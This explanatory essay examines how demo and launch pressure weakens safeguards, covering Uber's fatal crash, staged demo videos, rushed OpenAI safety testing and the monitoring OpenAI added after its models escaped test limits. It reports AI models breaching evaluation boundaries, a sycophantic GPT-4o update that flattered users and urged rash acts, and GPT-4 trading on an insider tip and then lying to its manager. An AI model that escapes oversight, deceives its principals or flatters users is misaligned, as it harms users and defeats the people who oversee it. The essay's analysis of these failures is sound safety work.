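The UK government's AI Security Institute kept some monitoring in place when it ran a similar test with the filters off. OpenAI (2026) describes 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test's limits. The evaluation began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The monitoring didn't prevent the misconduct and took up to three days to reveal it, but staff then contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison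 is imperfect, since the institute had given the models internet access on purpose and they did much less damage.

Cost may have contributed to OpenAI's decision. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers, so monitoring everything from the start would have been expensive. The public accounts don't show whether anyone proposed monitoring these evaluations before July and, if so, why the company decided against it. It's therefore unclear how much of the gap came from misjudging the risk and how much from giving less priority to work that outsiders don't see.

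### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. The same rule covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For the more advanced Astra models, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), and also cited evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The incident may therefore have sped up changes the company would have made anyway.

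The monitoring works in stages. Detectors that need little compute check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. Using stages can reduce false alarms as well as compute. If the detectors wrongly flag one harmless session in 100, and the investigators wrongly confirm one in 100 of those, only one harmless session in 10,000 would lead to someone being paged.

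OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the evaluation continued unless the staff on call had a reason to stop it. The June alert was real, so if it had counted as one of the most serious, the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the break-in.

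The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. If a team gets 15 a month and can't clear two of them in time, it will halt its work unnecessarily twice a month. Researchers waiting for results may then push to raise the threshold or class fewer alerts as serious. OpenAI is still deciding which kinds of behavior should trigger each level of response, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

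In late September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a test environment again and paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reported. Monitoring can't stop a model from trying to escape, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the new monitoring failed. A better test is how soon the staff found out about the escape and how long they took to stop it.

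## Safeguards turned down because they spoil the demonstration

Some safeguards raise false alarms that a demo audience notices, unlike a monitoring system, whose false alarms reach only the engineer on call. A self-driving car that brakes for a shadow jolts its passengers, and a customer-service agent that refuses a legitimate refund request embarrasses the presenter. A team with a safeguard like this has a reason to weaken it before the demo.

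In the earlier example of the engineer's 40 hours, an hour of safeguard work earned 0.2 units of credit. Work on a safeguard that interrupts demos may lose the engineer credit. Giving the team more time doesn't solve this problem, because weakening a safeguard can be as quick as changing one number. More time might help only when the team has put a safeguard off. Users can create the same pressure, as they did when their ratings favored a flattering model.

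### The false-alarm trade-off

Suppose a self-driving car scores each object it detects by how likely it is to require braking, and brakes when the score passes a threshold. At first the car makes 10 false stops per 100 miles and misses 1% of real hazards. Raising the threshold cuts false stops to 1 per 100 miles but increases missed hazards to 8%. The car meets a real hazard once every 10,000 miles, and the team has a 20-mile demo coming up.

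| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false stops in the demo | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of no more than one false stop in the demo | 41% | 98% |
| Chance that the demo exposes a missed hazard | 0.002% | 0.016% |
| False stops in a million miles | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed hazards in a million miles | 1 | 8 |

The stricter threshold will almost certainly make the demo go more smoothly, and only about one demo in 6,000 would expose a missed hazard (20/10,000 × 0.08). Over a million miles, though, the car would miss eight hazards instead of one.

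The stricter threshold could still be safer, because a false stop can cause a crash if another car is following too closely. Per million miles, the stricter threshold prevents 90,000 false stops but misses seven more hazards. It is therefore safer if more than about one in 13,000 false stops leads to a crash as bad as those caused by missed hazards. If a human operator catches nine in ten of the hazards the car misses, that rate falls to about one in 130,000.

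The team would need crash records from a great many miles of driving to choose the threshold on safety grounds. The demo gives the team a reason to choose the stricter threshold without those records. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but it might take months to write.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

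| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second |
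| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g or a very sudden change in braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over, but no alert sounded. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would slow down gently, even though braking hard would have softened the impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced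 the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

A rough calculation from the car's recorded speeds suggests that if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, under the limits Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 39. The delay probably made the impact much worse, but the software had already wasted most of the time in which the car could have avoided her.

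The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research group, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a dummy on a test track. Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching the system off: its radars and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

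The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But the NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture.

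### The chief executive's ride

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017. Boing Boing (2018) quotes a New York Times report that he had considered closing the self-driving unit before deciding that it mattered to Uber's future. The unit's Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress, and wanted to give him a ride in which no human had to intervene.

Business Insider, citing the Times, reported that the cars were struggling to meet a goal of 13 miles per intervention. If interventions came at random, even a car that met the goal would have had only about a 42% chance of completing the 11.2-mile test route in Tempe without one.

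In November 2018, Business Insider published a longer account based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. According to the documents, a member of the product team asked engineers in November 2017 to think about "rider-experience metrics" and to limit the car to one "bad experience" per ride at a big public demo planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They restored some of the swerving within weeks, but not the hard braking.

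The employees disagreed about the motive. Some believed that the unit's leaders wanted a smooth ride so that Khosrowshahi would think the car was further along than it was. They said the leaders feared he would cancel the project and end their highly paid jobs. Others blamed poor communication, saying teams didn't know which features their colleagues had disabled. In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, because a sudden maneuver was dangerous if the operator didn't take over and other drivers weren't paying attention.

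The documents therefore show that the request for smoother rides came just before the change to the brakes, but not that it caused the change. The engineers may already have been planning it. The NTSB doesn't settle the question either, because although none of its 19 findings mentions a demo, it relied on Uber's explanation of the delay's purpose. A false stop both endangers traffic and spoils a ride, so the engineers could have been worried about either or both.

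Anonymous accounts of this crash may also be unreliable. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed a leak that the software had detected Herzberg but decided that it didn't need to react right away. The final report showed that the software had mostly failed to predict her path. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a 4brad post by the self-driving-car commentator Brad Templeton, compares the early reports with the NTSB's findings and concludes that the reports were not very accurate. Business Insider's account, published a year before those findings, described a ban on emergency braking, but the NTSB found a delay and a set of limits.

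Several Uber employees told Business Insider that the unit paid bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not anyone had tested carefully. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since ended them. But it acknowledged in its own safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One was the number of miles a car drove without human help, which could discourage operators from taking over when they should.

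Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller sent an 890-word warning to the unit's head and to other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that some operators didn't seem to have been properly vetted or trained (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He also proposed putting a second operator back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

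Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, so much of the damage Miller described must have happened while people were driving or gone unrecorded. His email shows that the unit's leaders had a written warning about the operators, on whom the car depended in an emergency, but it doesn't show that the demo caused these problems. Five days was little time to retrain the operators, though Uber could have suspended testing, as it did the day after the crash.

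### The case for holding back the brakes

Templeton, in 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, accepts that the planned demo influenced the braking decision but defends part of the engineers' reasoning. A car that often brakes hard is dangerous because other drivers follow too closely. In 25 of the 37 incidents in Uber's records, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This fits the engineers' concern, although the records don't show how many of these collisions followed a false stop, and ordinary cars get hit from behind too. Templeton suggests having the car brake more readily when nobody is close behind it, as a compromise.

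He also argues that a prototype can safely do without emergency braking if a good operator is watching, since a person would usually notice a pedestrian earlier and brake more gently. Passengers at a demo might not even notice the operator stepping in. But Uber had made its operators less dependable as well. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which it said let it put more cars on the road. It had also given operators a tablet to make recording problems easier. The remaining operator now had to record problems while watching the road, with nobody alongside to notice if they were using a phone.

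Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Even so, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The lack of review looks like ordinary neglect of work that nobody sees. The incentive to impress Khosrowshahi might explain the braking, but it can't explain this omission, because reviewing more video would not have made a demo less smooth.

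The operator in Tempe had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought these successful trips had made her complacent. By the same calculation as for clean demo runs, 73 trips without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about 4% per trip. She could easily have felt that the trips were much stronger evidence than that.

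### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. When Uber replayed the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

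Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on during tests. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands should take priority. The technical conflict was real, but the companies resolved it within nine months once they had a strong enough reason to.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. This doesn't show that it could have removed the delay in 2017 without causing more false alarms, because the cars were driving much more slowly and had better software by the time it did. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had been planning some technical and operational changes before the crash, so not all of the improvement was a response to it.

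Uber also went back to putting two operators in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the operator at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. A separate safety department took over operator training, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. In 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

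The pressure to impress an audience seems to have continued. Documents obtained by Business Insider show that the unit's leaders were told in September 2018 to plan a very public demo by 2019. But with these changes in place, a team that wanted a smoother ride would have had to persuade more people before it could weaken the brakes.

### Staged demonstrations

A company can also hide a system's limits by choosing or editing what the audience sees. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself to the company's offices in Palo Alto. Tesla wrote in the opening text that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the video was made in a 2022 deposition, which Reuters reported in January 2023. He testified that the company had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over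 during test runs, and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could already use.

Google made its December 2023 Gemini video by giving the model still images and written prompts, but the video appeared to show the model watching a person's hands and talking about what it saw in real time. The prompt for one scene included a hint that the gestures were a game, but in the video Gemini seemed to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. Google noted under the video that it had shortened delays and answers, and described the prompts in a separate post, but someone who watched only the video could easily have missed this.

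Both videos misled viewers about what the systems could do. Neither is evidence that the company behind it had weakened a safeguard or neglected safety work. The Tesla drivers who took over were a safeguard that worked, although the finished video didn't show them taking over.

A misleading video might still weaken a safeguard later if customers believe the video and pay less attention to the road. The NTSB cited drivers' overreliance on automation as a cause of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. But the Florida crash happened before Tesla published its video, and drivers can become complacent simply because a system usually works.

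Tesla could cut the takeovers from its film without changing how the car drove, but Uber's team couldn't edit a live ride with Khosrowshahi in the back seat. To avoid a false stop on a live ride, a team has to change the car or have a human step in. If it changes the car, the new setting also affects everyone else on the road.

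## Launch dates and the safety testing of AI models

A team can leave every safeguard in place and still release something dangerous if it runs out of time for testing. Most testing happens late in a project, so testers lose time when earlier work overruns and the launch date doesn't move. People who spoke to reporters said this happened with at least two of OpenAI's models. Research on ordinary software gives some idea of what might happen when testing time is lost.

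### What deadlines do to software

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Of those that measured actual results in companies or experiments, seven found that time pressure made development more efficient, two found that it helped only up to a point, and two found that it made development less efficient. Nine found that it reduced quality, while three found the opposite. At least one of the nine results could easily be due to chance, but so could two of the three contrary results, and the third is a simple correlation that doesn't account for other differences between projects.

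Developers in a hurry tend to skip work that an audience wouldn't miss. According to interviews used for one of the models in the review, developers worked harder under pressure but began to leave out code reviews, documentation and tests of individual components. A study of a telecom company attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty algorithms but only 17% for missing or wrong functions, which a demo audience would be more likely to notice. This is consistent with deadlines mainly reducing work that the audience doesn't see, although the data come from a single company.

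Hurrying the testers can do less damage. In one experiment, people testing software by hand found fewer defects under time pressure but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, though someone would have to remove the duplicate reports. A company with a fixed launch date may be able to make up for lost days by adding testers, if the work can be divided.

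### Why developers hide their shortcuts

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School has described a team that fell behind while installing software in a new factory. According to INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), the developers chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, at a point when their role would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

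Austin (2001) used game theory in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* to explain why developers secretly take shortcuts. Two developers report to a manager who can't see the quality of their work. Each has a chance p of getting an impossible deadline and doesn't know whether the other has one too. A developer with an impossible deadline can report a delay or secretly take a shortcut. A developer who reports a delay loses an amount C of reputation if the colleague seems to be on time. A shortcut harms both developers by an amount Q, because a bad product reflects on everyone.

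Suppose the colleague always reports delays honestly. The colleague will be on time with probability 1 − p, so reporting a delay costs (1 − p)C on average. It is better than a shortcut when

(1 − p)C < Q, or p > 1 − Q/C

If C is 4 and Q is 2, the threshold is 0.5, so a developer benefits from taking a shortcut when fewer than half of deadlines are impossible. When more than half are impossible, missing a deadline is so common that it carries little stigma, and both developers can be honest. Austin therefore argues that managers can stop shortcuts by setting very tight deadlines, as long as they plan around separate, realistic estimates.

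The model also has a worse possible outcome, in which both developers keep taking shortcuts no matter how common impossible deadlines become. A developer who takes shortcuts always seems to be on time, so an honest colleague always looks bad by comparison.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on students who had nearly finished a software development course. The researchers set the penalties so that the threshold was 0.5. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. In the second, 124 students did short web-programming tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

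| Experiment | Planned chance of an impossible deadline | Impossible deadlines that led to a shortcut | All tasks that ended in a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
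| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues think the results support Austin, because students facing an impossible deadline were less likely to take a shortcut when such deadlines were common. But tighter deadlines also create more occasions for shortcuts. In the programming experiment, the share of all tasks that ended in a shortcut rose from 26% to 36%, so a manager who followed Austin's advice would have received more bad work.

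Austin's account of secrecy applies to product launches better than his remedy does. The remedy works only if people miss deadlines so often that nobody minds, and a company that has announced a date and invited the press will mind missing it a great deal.

### Releasing more often

Frequent releases also make a missed date matter less. In 2011 the web browser Firefox went from about one major release a year to one every six weeks, so a feature that wasn't ready could wait for the next release with little loss. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) found in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* that users did not encounter significantly more bugs after the change, and that developers fixed bugs faster. However, developers fixed a smaller share of the bugs, leaving harder ones for later versions, and the browser crashed sooner after people opened it.

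In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests. After Firefox moved to rapid releases, volunteers and staff ran more than twice as many tests a day, but there were fewer testers, and they concentrated on a narrower set of risky features. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) reports that finished Firefox fixes took longer to reach a release under the faster schedule.

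Regular deadlines don't affect every project the same way. In *Racing Against the Clock*, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025) measured technical debt day by day around 371 scheduled releases of eight open-source projects. In some projects, debt rose before more than half of the releases, while in others it stayed about the same. Their measure came from an automatic checker that estimates how long it would take to tidy the code, so their results can't show whether anyone skipped a safety test.

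### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI had about six months to test GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The Financial Times (2023) described how a red team, people who try to make a system misbehave, tested the model during that time. One member, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found somewhere to make the compound. OpenAI used such findings to block similar answers before the wider release.

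GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, got much less time. It was the company's first big chance to use a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Its sources were three people who spoke anonymously. One said "We basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

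A member of the team responsible for the tests, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the testing had taken a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

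Both sides therefore accept that the tests took a week. The party shows that OpenAI's leaders expected the model to pass, but the employees who complained expected that too, and the Post did not report any danger that the tests had missed. The fallback is better evidence about how much pressure the testers faced, because with a tested version ready, they could have reported a serious problem without making the company miss its launch date. In Austin's model, that would give them less to lose by being honest.

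The fallback would have helped less with an ambiguous result. The team had warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little time to analyse the findings. A clear failure needs little analysis, but a worrying score might mean that the model is dangerous or that the test is badly designed, and finding out which can take another round of testing.

Two former employees made broader complaints. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders said he had seen a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". But Saunders had left in February, so he was describing earlier products.

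### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had days to test the new model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester saying that this was when the company should be "more cautious, not less".

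To find out what a determined attacker could do with a model, testers can fine-tune it on specialised material, such as research on viruses, and see how much more dangerous it becomes. This takes custom data, outside experts and further training, so a company short of time has a reason to prefer a set of questions it can run overnight. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI, which had committed to fine-tuning tests of this kind, had done them only on older and less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

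A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. Customers then get a slightly different model from the one the testers saw.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

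Comparing six months with a few days somewhat exaggerates the change. GPT-4's red team was exploring a new kind of system largely by hand, and OpenAI could reuse what it learned when testing later models. The number of days also doesn't reflect how many people were testing or what tools they had. But these points can't explain why fine-tuning tests would stop at older models.

### Evidence from Musk v. Altman

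In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and that she said OpenAI was becoming less focused on research and more on commercial products.

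Campbell also said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 to Bing users in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her account is more believable because Musk's side would have gained more if she had called the model dangerous.

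Giving the board more time would not have prevented this, because a longer review makes no difference if a partner can release a model without waiting for it.

OpenAI called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board, who said, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. But he joined the board in August 2024, after the launches of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and as a director he has reason to defend the company. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Musk lost on 18 May because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had tested its models properly.

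### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's best-documented testing failure had little to do with a shortage of time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

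The problem began in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and user satisfaction. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

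OpenAI then put the update through several checks. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed tasks, such as mathematics and programming. An A/B test compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".

| Check | Result before launch | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse | Nothing that stopped the launch | Could block it |
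| Tests for false statements and deception | Not published | Mostly tracked progress |
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Counted in favor |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Counted in favor |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off | Leaders overruled them |
| A test for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process | None |

The tests that could block a launch mainly checked whether people could misuse the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated ten days before the release, also concentrates on capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. A model that encourages a distressed user to do something rash can pass these tests, because the user isn't misusing it and the harm doesn't come from a capability of that kind.

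OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company's researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research hadn't become part of the launch process. The expert testers hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to weigh good A/B test results against a few testers' vague unease, and it chose the test results. This was a reasonable mistake, because an A/B test draws on many users, whereas a few testers may simply dislike a new style. But the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Suppose users prefer the flattering version in 52% of comparisons. That lead could easily be chance after 1,000 comparisons but almost certainly isn't after 100,000, so a longer test would have made OpenAI more confident about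 releasing the wrong version.

Like a demo, an A/B test measures an audience's approval and can miss harms that appear only later. The update also used that approval to train the model.

OpenAI limited the failure to a few days by monitoring the update and rolling it back. It watched how people used the update over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

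The company promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even when its only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' judgment. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback. It also said it would announce small updates and list their known limitations.

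Blocking launches on a hunch will sometimes hold back good updates. If testers feel uneasy about five updates out of 20 and are right about one, OpenAI will delay four harmless updates to stop the bad one. That may be worthwhile if each delay lasts only a few days. Asking people to explain their decisions might help too. In an experiment described by Kuutila and colleagues, people choosing software under time pressure searched for information best when they also had to justify their choice in writing.

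### Whether automation can replace time

OpenAI's defense of shorter testing is partly right. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model at once, and the experiment with hurried testers suggests that people can also make up for lost time by working in parallel. But the harder a danger is to find, the faster a company must test to find it in a shorter period. A source quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said that GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

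Suppose a team takes an average of 60 days to find a particular danger, and discoveries come at random. Six months of testing would have a 95% chance of finding it, while a week would have an 11% chance. If automation made the search ten times as fast, the chance of finding it within a week would rise to 69%. For a week to match six months of the original testing, the search would have to be about 26 times as fast.

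Automation speeds up only the tests that someone has thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI could have run its misuse tests repeatedly without learning that the model was sycophantic. It can now test for sycophancy automatically because it has learned to look for it, so its next test for that problem may well be quicker and better than the last. People still need time to explore a model for problems nobody has listed.

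The flattering update also weakens the argument for testing checkpoints. OpenAI had tested many of the update's changes individually, and they seemed to cause trouble only in combination. A checkpoint may be nearly identical to the final model and still lack the last change that causes a problem. Starting early on a checkpoint is sensible if the testers then repeat the most important tests on the final version.

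### Finding faults after release

OpenAI also defends what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, learning from how people use it and improving the safeguards. The flattering update partly supports this approach. The company said one of its biggest lessons from the update was that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A laboratory test could hardly have included that use before anyone knew it was common.

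*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main objections to gradual rollouts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI risks, said they may expose the public to harmful behavior before anyone has dealt with it. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued that the approach works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems could be very different from the old ones.

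Even a small change can be risky if everyone gets it at once. Firefox releases a new version every six weeks, but each version spends at least 18 weeks in testing before its official release, with several versions in testing at the same time. Each version goes first to about 100,000 people, then to a million, then to 10 million, and finally to more than 100 million. By contrast, OpenAI expanded a change from a small A/B test to all of ChatGPT in two days.

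However, a slower rollout wouldn't necessarily have caught the flattery. The A/B test was already a small release, and it missed the problem because OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, none of which measured sycophancy in enough detail. Volunteers who could describe what bothered them would have been more likely to catch it.

A rollback, like a patch, can't undo every kind of harm. Restoring the previous GPT-4o couldn't take back advice people had already followed, and no rollback would help if a model had given someone workable instructions for a weapon. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, saying that it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch and relies on real use more for subtle problems such as changes in tone.

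In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of GPT-2, a text generator it released in stages in 2019. OpenAI had written that its caution came from a mistaken idea of how AI would develop. Brundage replied that the staged release had been an early example of iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He worried that the new account implied staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". The testers who felt uneasy in April 2025 faced much the same burden of proof.

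### Testing times in 2026

The best-known figures on testing time end with o3. More recent disputes have been about whether OpenAI applied the safeguards it had promised. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes one from February 2026, when safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, without safeguards its own rules required. The company disputed that the rules required them in this case, and neither side's argument depended on how long the tests had taken.

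The hacking evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face provide indirect evidence about how long testing takes. They ran for more than three weeks, with a short interruption, compared with one week for all of GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk evaluations. That duration isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the hacking evaluations covered more than one model and might not have been the last step before a release. They also show that longer testing creates additional risks when the test environment isn't secure.

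### Whose accounts reach the public

Most of what outsiders know about testing times comes from employees who were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter. Employees rarely contact reporters about tests that finished on schedule. Suppose a company rushes the tests for four of its 20 launches. If half of the rushed launches lead to a news story but only 2% of the others do, 86% of the stories will be about rushed tests, even though the company rushed the tests for only a fifth of its launches.

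Other pressures keep failures out of the news. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. Employees may also not know enough to complain. One told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so "siloed" that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". Published stories can therefore exaggerate how often companies rush their tests, yet still leave out many cases where this happened.

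The same silos make the complaints harder to interpret. A tester who had three days with a model may not know that another team had three weeks, or that an automated test had been running since the previous month. A manager who says that testing was sufficient may not have heard from the tester who ran out of time.

Details that someone had a reason to hide deserve more weight. An OpenAI representative confirmed that GPT-4o's tests took a week and said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." The company also said publicly that it had overruled its testers in April 2025. For o3, it publicly defended the quality of the tests but didn't give their dates. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing, for each model, when testing began and ended, which version the testers had, and which planned tests they didn't finish.

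## Safety work that gains from being demonstrable

Some safety work gives a company more to show at a launch. A red team can present the most alarming answer it got from a model, and a chart can show that the new model refuses more dangerous requests than the old one. Researchers can also set up a situation where a model misbehaves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader with orders to make money within the law. It traded on an insider tip, then gave its manager a false explanation.

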